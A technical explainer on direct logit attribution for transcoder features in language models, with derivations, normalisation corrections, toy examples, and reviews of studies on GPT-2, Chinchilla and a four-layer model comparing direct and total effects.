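# Direct logit attribution and causal tests for transcoder features in language models

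## Features, transcoders and the paths through a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its weights and internal activity. For language models, researchers often want to know which internal components led the model to give one answer rather than another. A common first tool is direct logit attribution, which scores each component by how much it directly adds to the model's output. Researchers then use the scores to choose which components to test in experiments.

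*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) plants a concept in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google, and asks the model whether it detects anything. Sometimes the model answers No where it might have said Yes. One class of features that bear on that answer has hundreds of thousands of members. That is too many to switch off one at a time, rerunning the model each time, let alone in combination, so researchers need a shortlist of features to test. Choosing it requires understanding what a feature is and the paths by which it can affect the answer.

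### The residual stream and the logit difference

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Each layer then adds to it twice. First a set of attention heads add their outputs, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, adds its own:

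x_mid = x_pre + Σ_h attn_h(x_pre, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Some models compute the two additions in parallel, which changes the input to the MLP but not the addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum, although a later layer can cancel it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

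After the last layer the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u_t for every token t in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit:

logit_t = u_t · norm(x_final)

A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates them and divides by their total, so a constant added to every logit changes nothing. For this reason a single logit is a poor thing to explain. A component that raises Yes by two and No by two has done nothing for the choice between them. The better target is the logit difference:

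logit_Yes − logit_No = (u_Yes − u_No) · norm(x_final) = log(p_Yes / p_No)

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-2 had to finish a sentence with one of two names, the correct name led by 3.55 logits on average. A lead of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The formula also shows why attribution is possible. The final vector is a sum over components, so if one holds the rescaling fixed, the logit difference is a sum over the same components. The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding along what Elhage and colleagues call the direct path. Such a model can only use the current token to predict the next one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". A component in the middle of a large model also has a direct path, which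 runs along the residual stream from the point where the component writes to the output, without passing through any later layer.

### Attention moves information and MLPs do not

An MLP at one token position takes in the vector at that position and nothing else. Only attention carries information from one position to another. The output of a head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j, and the weights A_ij are positive numbers that sum to one over the positions up to and including i. Two separate computations meet in this expression. The query-key (QK) computation, a softmax over the products x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, produces the weights and so decides where the head looks. The output-value (OV) computation, the matrix product W_O W_V, decides what the head copies from the positions it looks at.

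The separation between the QK and OV parts can be seen in very small models. Elhage and colleagues found a head in a one-layer model that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK part attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and the OV part promotes both "mind" and "bay", because its output depends only on the word attended to. The same head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

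Because the two parts are separable, a researcher can study one while holding the other fixed. As a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues propose running the model once to record every A_ij, then running it again with those recorded weights in place. In their attention-only models, with normalisation set aside, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. Frozen attention, as this is called, makes much of the later mathematics tractable, but it hides any influence a component has on where a head attends.

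Attribution also depends on position, because the model computes its next token from the vector at the last position of the prompt. A feature active ten tokens earlier writes into a different vector and can affect the answer only through attention. Its contribution along the direct path is exactly zero, however important the feature may be. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* illustrates how much can depend on attention. Using corrupted activations in all of GPT-2's attention heads changed the correct name's average lead from 3.55 to −3.55, an equally strong preference for the wrong name.

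### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in an MLP are active on many unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to find directions in the vector space that have a more consistent meaning, and analyze these instead of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model, expresses it as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and tries to rebuild x from them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a public set of such dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, give the form now in use:

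f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one feature. The function σ, a JumpReLU, leaves a value alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The first term of the loss penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second counts the active features, so that training pushes towards few of them. (McDougall and colleagues say "latents" for these learned units and keep "features" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. Most of the literature uses "features" for both.)

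### Transcoders and their error

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model. A transcoder describes a computation. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce that MLP's output, again through a wide layer in which few units are active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

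loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and the last term penalises the sum of the activations. Feature i has an encoder vector e_i, a row of W_enc, which determines how strongly the feature is active. It also has a decoder direction d_i, a column of W_dec, which is what the feature adds to the output per unit of activation. Written out for one token, the MLP's output is

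MLP(x) = Σ_i z_i d_i + b_dec + r(x)

The last term, r(x), is the reconstruction error, the part of the real output that the dictionary misses. An analysis that covers only features leaves out this error, which is rarely negligible. McDougall and colleagues measure it in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the squared error with that of always guessing the average. The other measure is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The two measures can diverge because the first doesn't reflect what later layers do with the error. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed metric for dictionary quality.

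Using transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders seems to sacrifice little interpretability or accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, shuffled them, and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable, which is no real difference in samples of 50. On the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, transcoders did as well or better in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though the team had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

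Gemma Scope 2 provides transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer and a target of roughly 10 or 100 active at a time. The 27B model has 62 layers, so its transcoders have between one million and 16 million features in total. Even at the denser setting, only about 6,000 of them are active on a typical token, and inactive features add nothing to the output. Some of these transcoders also have a skip connection, an extra term W_skip x that captures the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. This term improves the reconstruction, but it isn't part of any feature, so rankings of features omit its contribution.

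### From one feature to the next

Transcoders have an advantage over autoencoders for studying how one feature influences another. If an autoencoder finds one feature before an MLP and another after it, the path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature drives a later one, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

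With transcoders in place of the MLPs the calculation is short. Feature i in an early layer adds z_i d_i to the residual stream. A later transcoder takes the dot product of its encoder vector e_j with the whole stream, and since the stream is a sum, the share that comes directly from feature i is

z_i (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i varies with the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights. The normalisation before each MLP rescales the contribution, and analysts usually hold that factor fixed. If the dot product is negative, feature i suppresses feature j. For example, with an activation of 10 and a dot product of −0.3, feature i lowers the input of feature j by 3. If the rest of the stream supplies 4 and feature j has a threshold of 2, its input falls to 1 and its activation drops from 4 to zero. The contributions to a feature's input add up exactly, but its activation need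 not change in proportion to them.

The same reasoning applies across positions. An attention head's OV matrix transforms the contribution of an earlier token, and the attention weight scales it, before the dot product with the encoder vector is taken. Dunefsky and colleagues treat that weight as given and do not analyse how the model computed it.

A cross-layer transcoder relaxes the rule that a feature writes only to its own layer. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

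ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) a_k

Here a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. Similar features often recur in successive layers. To reduce this duplication, a cross-layer transcoder can replace them with a single feature that has several decoder directions.

Cross-layer transcoders still approximate a model's MLPs only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded easy tokens. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source training library in *CLT-Forge* and report about 0.7 to 0.8 of the variance explained on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.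 Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, so work on the 27B model relies on single-layer transcoders.

### Mediators, circuits and three questions about a feature

Nothing in a transcoder's training loss concerns any particular answer. The loss rewards a close match to the MLP's output, and a feature can help with that match without making any difference to whether the model says Yes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, for this reason class sparse autoencoders as correlational. Their own framework comes from the statistics of causation. A mediator is any node on the way from input to output: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a learned direction such as a feature. To measure its importance one sets it to another value and records the change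 in some output measure m, for instance the logit difference:

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value the mediator takes on input x without intervention, and "do" marks an intervention that sets it to z₂. Mueller and colleagues call the result an indirect effect because they measure it relative to the input x, whose influence passes through z. For the feature itself, the same number is a total effect, since every later layer is recomputed with the altered value.

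A circuit is a set of mediators and connections that together account for most of a model's behaviour on some task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and found that seven kinds of attention heads were involved. The paper reports that the circuit fails the hardest of its tests. A circuit can also perform better on a task than the full model. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports a circuit for the same task with a logit difference of 3.62, against 3.55 for all of GPT-2, presumably because some of the omitted heads favour the wrong name.

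It is easy to confuse what activates a feature, what it writes, and what changes without it. Dunefsky and colleagues examined all three in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 contributes much of this behavior. The encoder vectors showed that the MLP's most variable features activate on years within a certain range. The decoder directions showed that these features promote the numbers after that range and suppress those before it. To test what depends on the features, the team set all but the top few to zero and measured how well the model still preferred later years. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance.

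Adding the 24th feature to the set sharply reduced performance. Its decoder direction raised the logits of all two-digit numbers about equally, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest might explain the drop. This explanation looks incomplete, because raising every year's logit equally leaves the differences between them unchanged. Some of the drop probably came through the final layer or the normalisation, an effect that would be hard to detect from the decoder direction alone.

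The three inquiries require very different amounts of computation. Calculating what a feature writes towards Yes or No takes one dot product, and a single run of the model gives the activations of every feature. Finding out what changes without a feature takes a fresh run for each feature or set of features, repeated over many prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore ranks its transcoder features by activation times alignment with the Yes−No direction, and selects 200 features from each end of the ranking for ablation.

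## Direct logit attribution of a single feature

This kind of ranking uses direct logit attribution (DLA), which computes how much of the logit difference each feature contributes directly at the last token position.

### Deriving the score

With each MLP output split into its features, a constant and the reconstruction error, the residual stream after the last layer is

x_final = x_embed + Σ_l attn_l + Σ_l (Σ_i z_i d_i + b_l + r_l)

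The model then normalises the vector. Gemma 3 uses RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's root-mean-square size s and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g:

norm(x) = g ⊙ x / s, where s = √(mean(x²) + ε)

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned constant. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, researchers can absorb all of these steps into the neighbouring weights except the division, because s depends on the whole vector. With the gain absorbed into the unembedding vectors, the logit difference becomes

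logit_Yes − logit_No = x_final · (u_Yes − u_No) / s

Now hold s at the value it took in the actual run and substitute the sum for x_final. The right-hand side breaks into one term per component, and the term for feature i is its score:

DLA_i = z_i × (d_i · (u_Yes − u_No)) / s

The dot product in the middle is the feature's alignment with the answer. It depends only on the weights, while the activation z_i and the denominator s vary with the prompt.

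Suppose a feature has an activation of 40 and an alignment of −0.15, and the denominator is 5. Its score is 40 × (−0.15) / 5 = −1.2 logits. Because the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds, the feature multiplies the odds of Yes against No by e^−1.2, or about 0.30. If the odds would otherwise be 4 to 1 in favour of Yes, the feature lowers them to about 1.2 to 1. Counting only those two answers, the probability of Yes falls from 80% to 55%.

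As long as s stays fixed, the scores of all the features, the embedding, the attention heads, the constants and the errors sum exactly to the observed logit difference, and the score of a set of 200 features is the sum of their individual scores.

### What the fixed denominator hides

Removing a feature from the final vector also changes the vector's size, and therefore the denominator. Suppose that in the example above x_final · (u_Yes − u_No) is 10, so that the logit difference is 2. The feature contributes −6 to that 10, so removing it raises the numerator to 16. If the denominator stayed at 5, the logit difference would rise by 1.2, to 3.2. But if the shorter vector has a denominator of 4.8, the difference rises to 3.33, and the feature's true direct effect is −1.33.

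Write N for the numerator, c for the feature's part of it and s′ for the denominator without the feature. The gap is then

true direct effect − DLA = (N − c) × (1/s − 1/s′)

The factor N − c is the contribution of everything else in the stream. A feature with no alignment, which DLA scores as zero, can therefore still have a direct effect if it lengthens the vector and so shrinks the logit difference that the other components produce.

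Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between DLA and the true direct effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They computed each head's true direct effect by subtracting its output from the final vector and normalising again. On average the two differed by 49% of the typical size of the effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of s, and the gap fell to zero, as the algebra requires. The gap was 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. Replacing the denominator reduces accuracy only slightly in the GPT-2 family, but most models that researchers want to study still divide by s.

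A single feature writes less than a whole head, but that alone doesn't make the relative error smaller, because halving a small write roughly halves both its projection and its effect on the denominator. The choice of target matters more. Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of the correct next token, which can be large. When a model is close to undecided between Yes and No, N for the logit difference is near zero, and the correction nearly vanishes for a small feature. DLA on the logit difference should then be considerably more accurate than the 49% suggests.

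There is also some evidence that the pattern of scores can be reliable even when their size is not. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, projected the outputs of individual MLP neurons onto the tokens for two-digit years, then repeated the analysis with path patching, which changes a component's output along one chosen path, here the direct path, and recomputes the logits. For the three most important neurons in the layer, the results were almost the same except in magnitude. This supports using the scores to identify which years a neuron favours, but gives less support for using them to rank many components with similar scores.

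### Choices that change a ranking

The researcher must make several decisions when applying the formula, and some of them can completely reorder the list. The table shows three invented features, with a denominator of 5 in both the test run and the control run.

| Feature | Activation, test | Activation, control | Alignment with Yes | Alignment with No | Score on Yes alone | Score on Yes − No | Change from control |
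|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature C has the largest score on the Yes logit, but it raises the No logit just as much, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Feature A has the largest score on the logit difference. But A is equally active in the control run, which leaves B as the only feature that can explain why the two runs differ.

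To explain why the model leans towards No at all, a researcher can use the plain score, which compares the feature's activation with zero. To explain why an intervention altered the answer, the change in activation from a control run is more suitable. Plain scores also depend on which run is used. For example, the "gate" features in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* promote No by default and become less active when the model detects an injected concept, so their plain scores are largest in runs without an injection. If the denominator s differs between the control and intervention runs, a feature's score changes even when its activation doesn't, unless the researcher uses the same s for both.

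Averaging scores over prompts favors features that are always active. For a fixed pair of answer tokens, a transcoder feature's score has the same sign on every prompt where it is active, because its activation is never negative and its alignment never changes. Its scores therefore don't cancel in an average, but prompts where it is inactive pull the average toward zero. A feature that contributes −1.2 on one prompt in twenty and nothing on the rest averages −0.06. A feature with the same alignment and a constant activation of 4 averages −0.12 and ranks higher, even though its contribution is small on every prompt. Ranking on a single prompt can instead pick up features that matter only for the wording or numbers in that prompt.

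Gemma models need an additional correction. They normalise an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, as well as normalising its input. If a transcoder reproduces the output before this second step, what feature i really adds to the stream is

z_i × (g_post ⊙ d_i) / s_post

where s_post is the size of the MLP's whole output at that token and g_post is another learned gain. Two features with the same activation and the same alignment can then differ fivefold in their contribution if s_post is 2 in one layer and 10 in another. Leaving out s_post can't reorder features within a layer, because they all share it, but it can badly distort comparisons across the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Leaving out the gain can distort both. If the transcoder reproduces the output after the second step, its decoder directions already include the correction.

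Because the terms sum to the logit difference, one can also calculate the part that no feature accounts for. Suppose the logit difference is −2.0, with attention heads contributing 0.5, features −1.4 and reconstruction errors −1.1. Any ranking of features would then omit more than two-fifths of the push towards No. This can happen even when a dictionary's overall reconstruction error is low, because training reduces the error summed over every direction in the space, while the logit difference depends on only one.

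### From the logit lens to features

The idea of reading internal states as token scores is older than feature dictionaries. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, proposed the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there.

lens_l(t) = u_t · norm(x_l)

Applying the lens after each layer shows roughly where the final answer becomes the top prediction. The difference between two successive readings is roughly what one layer added. DLA projects the output of a single component instead of the whole stream. Baroni and colleagues trace the method to nostalgebraist's post, to the direct path in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and to the study of attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The names overlap, and Hanna and colleagues use "logit lens"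 for the projection of single heads and neurons.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state as if that state were final, which can mislead when later layers transform it. DLA applies the same matrix to a component's output and doesn't need this assumption, because that output remains a term in the final sum.

### The greater-than task

Dunefsky and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply DLA to transcoder features, in their 2024 study of how GPT-2 small predicts the year a war ended. The result is now of historical interest. The task was a good test of whether features give a simpler account than neurons do, because the model has only 124 million parameters, the answer is one token, and Hanna and colleagues had already partly worked out the mechanism from neurons.

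The team ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the features of the layer-10 transcoder by how much their activations varied, not by DLA. They used variation because a feature that helps to compare years has to respond differently to 1705 and 1795. For each of the top features, they then calculated two profiles over the 100 two-digit numbers. The DLA profile gives the feature's contribution to each number as an output. The other profile, which they call a de-embedding score, estimates how strongly each number as an input would activate the feature.

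The starting year comes earlier in the sentence, so the second profile has to be traced through attention. Dunefsky and colleagues followed the connections from features in the first MLP, through one attention head in layer 9, to the features in layer 10. Using only the weights, they found two-digit numbers among the tokens most strongly tied to these connections. This is unlikely to be chance, since only about 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. Together, the two profiles support the account described above, that the features promote the years after the range they respond to.

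To compare features with neurons, the team took the 100 most variable of each, set all but the top k to zero, and measured the probability that the model gave to correct years minus the probability it gave to incorrect ones:

Σ_{y′ > y} p_{y′} − Σ_{y′ ≤ y} p_{y′}

Here y is the starting year, and the probabilities come from a softmax over the year tokens alone. For any k below 24, k features did better than k neurons, and it took many more neurons to match a handful of features. Even the complete transcoder did worse than the original MLP, so part of the mechanism remained in the reconstruction error.

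The harmful 24th feature has a nearly flat profile over the years, so a DLA score for later years minus earlier years would have been close to zero and would have placed it among the harmless features. The experiment as a whole supports transcoders as a compact description of the layer. It does not test whether a DLA ranking would have found the same features, because they were selected by variance and DLA was used only afterwards to describe what they write.

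### A replication with cross-layer transcoders

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire returned to the task with a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small. The transcoder had 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in all. To pick features, Goodfire built an attribution graph, which also counts influence through other features, for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then took the 16 features with the strongest links to each of the top ten output tokens.

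DLA needs a small change here, because a cross-layer feature has several decoder directions. Goodfire added them up before projecting them:

DLA_f(t) = a_f × (Σ_{k ≥ l} d_f^(l→k)) · u_t

where l is the layer that the feature reads from and a_f is its activation. This version leaves out the final denominator, so it is suited to comparing output years for one prompt and less suited to comparing sizes between prompts. Goodfire calculated it for about 100 starting years and plotted each feature as a grid, with starting years down the side and predicted years along the top.

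The results partly matched those of Hanna and colleagues. The feature with the strongest link to the answer "18", in layer 8, promoted years above about 12 and suppressed those below. Another feature did the same with a boundary near 15. However, the layer-8 feature promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. One feature was active only for starting years from 06 to 14 and promoted years between about 10 and 30. Another was active only for 11, the year in the prompt that Goodfire had used for selection. The feature ranked 14th in influence favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction. Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier work, such as one that promoted even numbers after odd ones and one that promoted multiples of five.

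Goodfire was puzzled that these grids often disagreed with the texts on which the same features were most active, and suggested that the method might miss interactions because it scores each feature in isolation. The formula explains at least part of the disagreement. A feature's score on a given output year is its activation times a fixed number, so every row of its grid is the same profile scaled by the activation. A single feature can switch off when the war begins in 1790, but it can't move its boundary from 12 to 91. Comparing years requires a set of features with different boundaries, each active over its own range of starting years. DLA can describe each of these features correctly without showing the comparison, which depends on which features are active together.

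Some of the narrow features were probably selected because Goodfire used only one prompt, and Goodfire says that combining many prompts might have removed distractors. The analysis also covered only the final token position, where DLA applies. Goodfire did not ablate the features, so it is unclear whether the one that favours small numbers affects the answer.

### How many features predict tokens directly

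A feature that promotes later years is easy to read from its output weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights alone to measure how common such features are in the sparse autoencoders of three models. They projected each feature's decoder direction onto the whole vocabulary and applied three tests to the result. The ten highest-scoring tokens had to be similar as strings, their embeddings had to point in similar directions, and the scores had to concentrate on a few tokens. One feature that passed, in Gemma-2-9B, had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens.

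On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. About a quarter of the features in these dictionaries therefore directly predict a recognisable group of tokens. This share depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass any one test by construction. With cut-offs at the 25th percentile, about half of the features pass all three tests in the Gemma models and a third in Llama. At the 75th percentile, the shares drop to 10% in the Gemma models and 7% in Llama.

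The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama, almost no early features pass, and the share climbs to more than half in the last layer. In the Gemma models, the share is high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. Liu and Deng connect this with the fact that Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a direction that represents an input token also tends to promote that token as an output.

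The researchers also checked the prediction by ablation. In two of the models, they removed features that had passed, each on the text that activated it most, and recorded the logit of the feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the layer. Removing a paired feature that had failed all three tests, at the same position, typically changed that logit by about 0.1 or less. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the logit measured was always that of the passing feature's top token. But the whole output distribution also changed far more when the removed feature had passed. A more serious problem is that the researchers matched the pairs on the length of their decoder vectors and not on activation. The features that passed were at their peak activation, so they probably wrote more into the residual stream.

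DLA can still be informative about the other three-quarters, because it gives a number to every active feature at the last position, and a feature can favour No over Yes without having a coherent list of top tokens. The tests also cover only the tokens that a feature promotes, so they can miss a feature that mainly suppresses Yes. Transcoders may also differ from the autoencoders that Liu and Deng examined, since transcoders describe what an MLP adds to the stream rather than the state of the stream.

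The count does suggest that a high score needs checking for most features. Two vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so nearly every feature has a slight alignment with Yes − No. With an activation of 400 and a denominator of 5, an alignment of 0.01 is enough for a score of 0.8. A researcher can check for this easily by listing the tokens that each shortlisted feature promotes and suppresses most.

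Low scores are harder to interpret, especially in early layers. If early features in a model such as Llama rarely predict tokens, a DLA ranking will consist mostly of late features, regardless of how much the early ones contribute. Liu and Deng found many features whose decoder directions strongly affect where the next layer's heads attend. Such a feature can greatly change the answer and still get the same score as a feature with no effect.

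## Direct effect, total effect and misleading rankings

A feature with a score of zero can change the answer, and a feature with a high score can have almost no effect on it if later layers undo most of what the feature wrote. DLA gives the correct direct effect in both cases, but it is a mistake to treat that as the total effect.

### The three effects

Take one feature at the last token position, with activation z in the original run and a reference value z*, usually zero. Let L(z) stand for everything that later layers write to the final vector when the feature's activation is z, and let m be the resulting logit difference between Yes and No. Then

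direct effect = m(z, L(z)) − m(z*, L(z))

indirect effect = m(z*, L(z)) − m(z*, L(z*))

total effect = m(z, L(z)) − m(z*, L(z*))

A researcher measures the direct effect by changing only the feature's direct contribution to the output, while keeping the later layers' outputs from the original run. For the total effect, the researcher changes the feature's activation and recomputes every later layer. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. If it is positive, the feature pushes the output towards Yes, and ablating the feature lowers the logit difference by that amount.

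When the final denominator s is held fixed, the logit difference is a sum. The direct effect is then (z − z*) times the alignment, divided by s, whatever the later layers do. If z* is zero, this is the DLA score. When the denominator can change, the split between direct and indirect effects depends on which path the researcher alters first, but the total effect stays the same.

### From a ranking to a cause

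When researchers treat a DLA ranking as a list of causes, they rely on an inference like this:

1. The top-ranked features write towards the answer.
2. Whatever writes towards the answer helps to cause it.
3. So the top-ranked features are the mediators of the answer.

The first statement is true by the definition of the score, apart from the normalisation error. The second is also true for features in the last MLP, because no later layer reads their output, but it can be false for earlier features. An earlier feature's total effect has the same sign as its score only if its indirect effect has the same sign as its direct effect or is smaller in magnitude, and DLA doesn't show whether either condition holds. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that features which write nothing towards the answer don't cause it.

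A toy model shows both failures. Suppose the final normalisation divides by 1 and only four features affect the choice between Yes and No. Feature A has an activation of 2 and an alignment of +1.5. Feature B, in a later layer, gains 1.4 units of activation for each unit of A and has an alignment of −1. Feature C has an activation of 3 and an alignment of zero, but each unit of C lowers the activation of a later feature, D, by one unit. This reduces D's activation from 5 to 2. D has an alignment of −0.5.

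| Feature | Activation | Alignment | DLA | Logit difference after ablation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1.5 | +3.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 2.8 | −1.0 | −2.8 | +2.0 | −2.8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

With all four features active, the logit difference is −0.8. Feature A adds 3.0 towards Yes, but B writes −2.8 in response to A, so removing A lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Removing C raises D's activation to 5, so D writes −2.5 instead of −1.0 and the logit difference falls by 1.5. DLA therefore ranks A as the largest source of support for Yes, while ablation ranks C first.

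The four DLA scores add up to the logit difference of −0.8. The total effects add up to −2.1, because B's −2.8 counts towards the totals of both A and B, and C's total includes the 1.5 by which C weakens D's push towards No. Total effects therefore can't be read as each feature's share of the answer, and adding them up doesn't predict the effect of ablating several features together. For example, A and B have total effects of +0.2 and −2.8, which sum to −2.6, but the total effect of the pair is +0.2.

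DLA gives the right total effect for A and B together, since 3.0 − 2.8 is 0.2. With a fixed denominator, the DLA score of a set equals its total effect whenever no later component outside the set responds to it. But A and B are at opposite ends of the ranking, so a shortlist taken from one end would not include both.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues made an early comparison of direct and total effects in a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. For every attention head and MLP, they calculated the direct effect on the correct letter's logit, relative to the average logit for A, B, C and D, and averaged the results over 128 prompts.

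A few components had fairly large direct effects, and many had small ones. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 components, so the team had narrowed the search to fewer than 1% of them.

To measure total effects, the team ran the model on one question, inserted a component's output from another question, usually with a different correct letter, and measured how far the logits moved towards the second question's answer. The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, which would resemble what B does to A in the toy model. They also considered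 that mixing activations from two prompts, or holding the denominator fixed, might have distorted the comparison.

Like feature C, one head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it influences where later heads attend. It was still among the 45, but a similar head with a slightly smaller direct effect would have been left off the list.

When the team inserted the outputs of all 45 components at once, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the second question. This is weaker evidence for the selection than it may seem, because the team had chosen these components for supplying most of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Inserting all of them therefore inserts most of that effect.

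Lieberum and colleagues recommend keeping only components that also have a high total effect, but they decided not to do this themselves. The total effects varied widely between prompts, and even some components with a median total effect of zero mattered on particular questions. Almost all of the 45 components also appeared to harm the answer whenever the correct letter was B, which they could not explain. Other components may have caused this by compensating in a way that they do only after an intervention. A total effect measured on a few prompts can therefore be misleading too.

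### Erasure in a four-layer model

The Chinchilla results left it unclear whether later layers cancel the output of earlier ones. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) found a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. Janiak, Rager and colleagues looked for memory management, Elhage and colleagues' term for a later component freeing space in the residual stream by deleting what an earlier one wrote.

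To track how much of a component's output survives, they used a projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the stream still contains the full output along its original direction, and a ratio of 0 means none remains.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head and together removed about 91% of its output in the median case. To test whether they were responding to that output, the team subtracted it from the information these heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the first-layer head's output.

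The deletion also appeared in the logits. On 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues compared the first head's DLA score with the score of the part of the later heads' output that depended on the first head. Both scores measured contributions to the logit difference between the two most likely next tokens. The scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the later heads removed about 0.61 logits for each logit that the first head appeared to add, so on average less than half of its apparent contribution remained.

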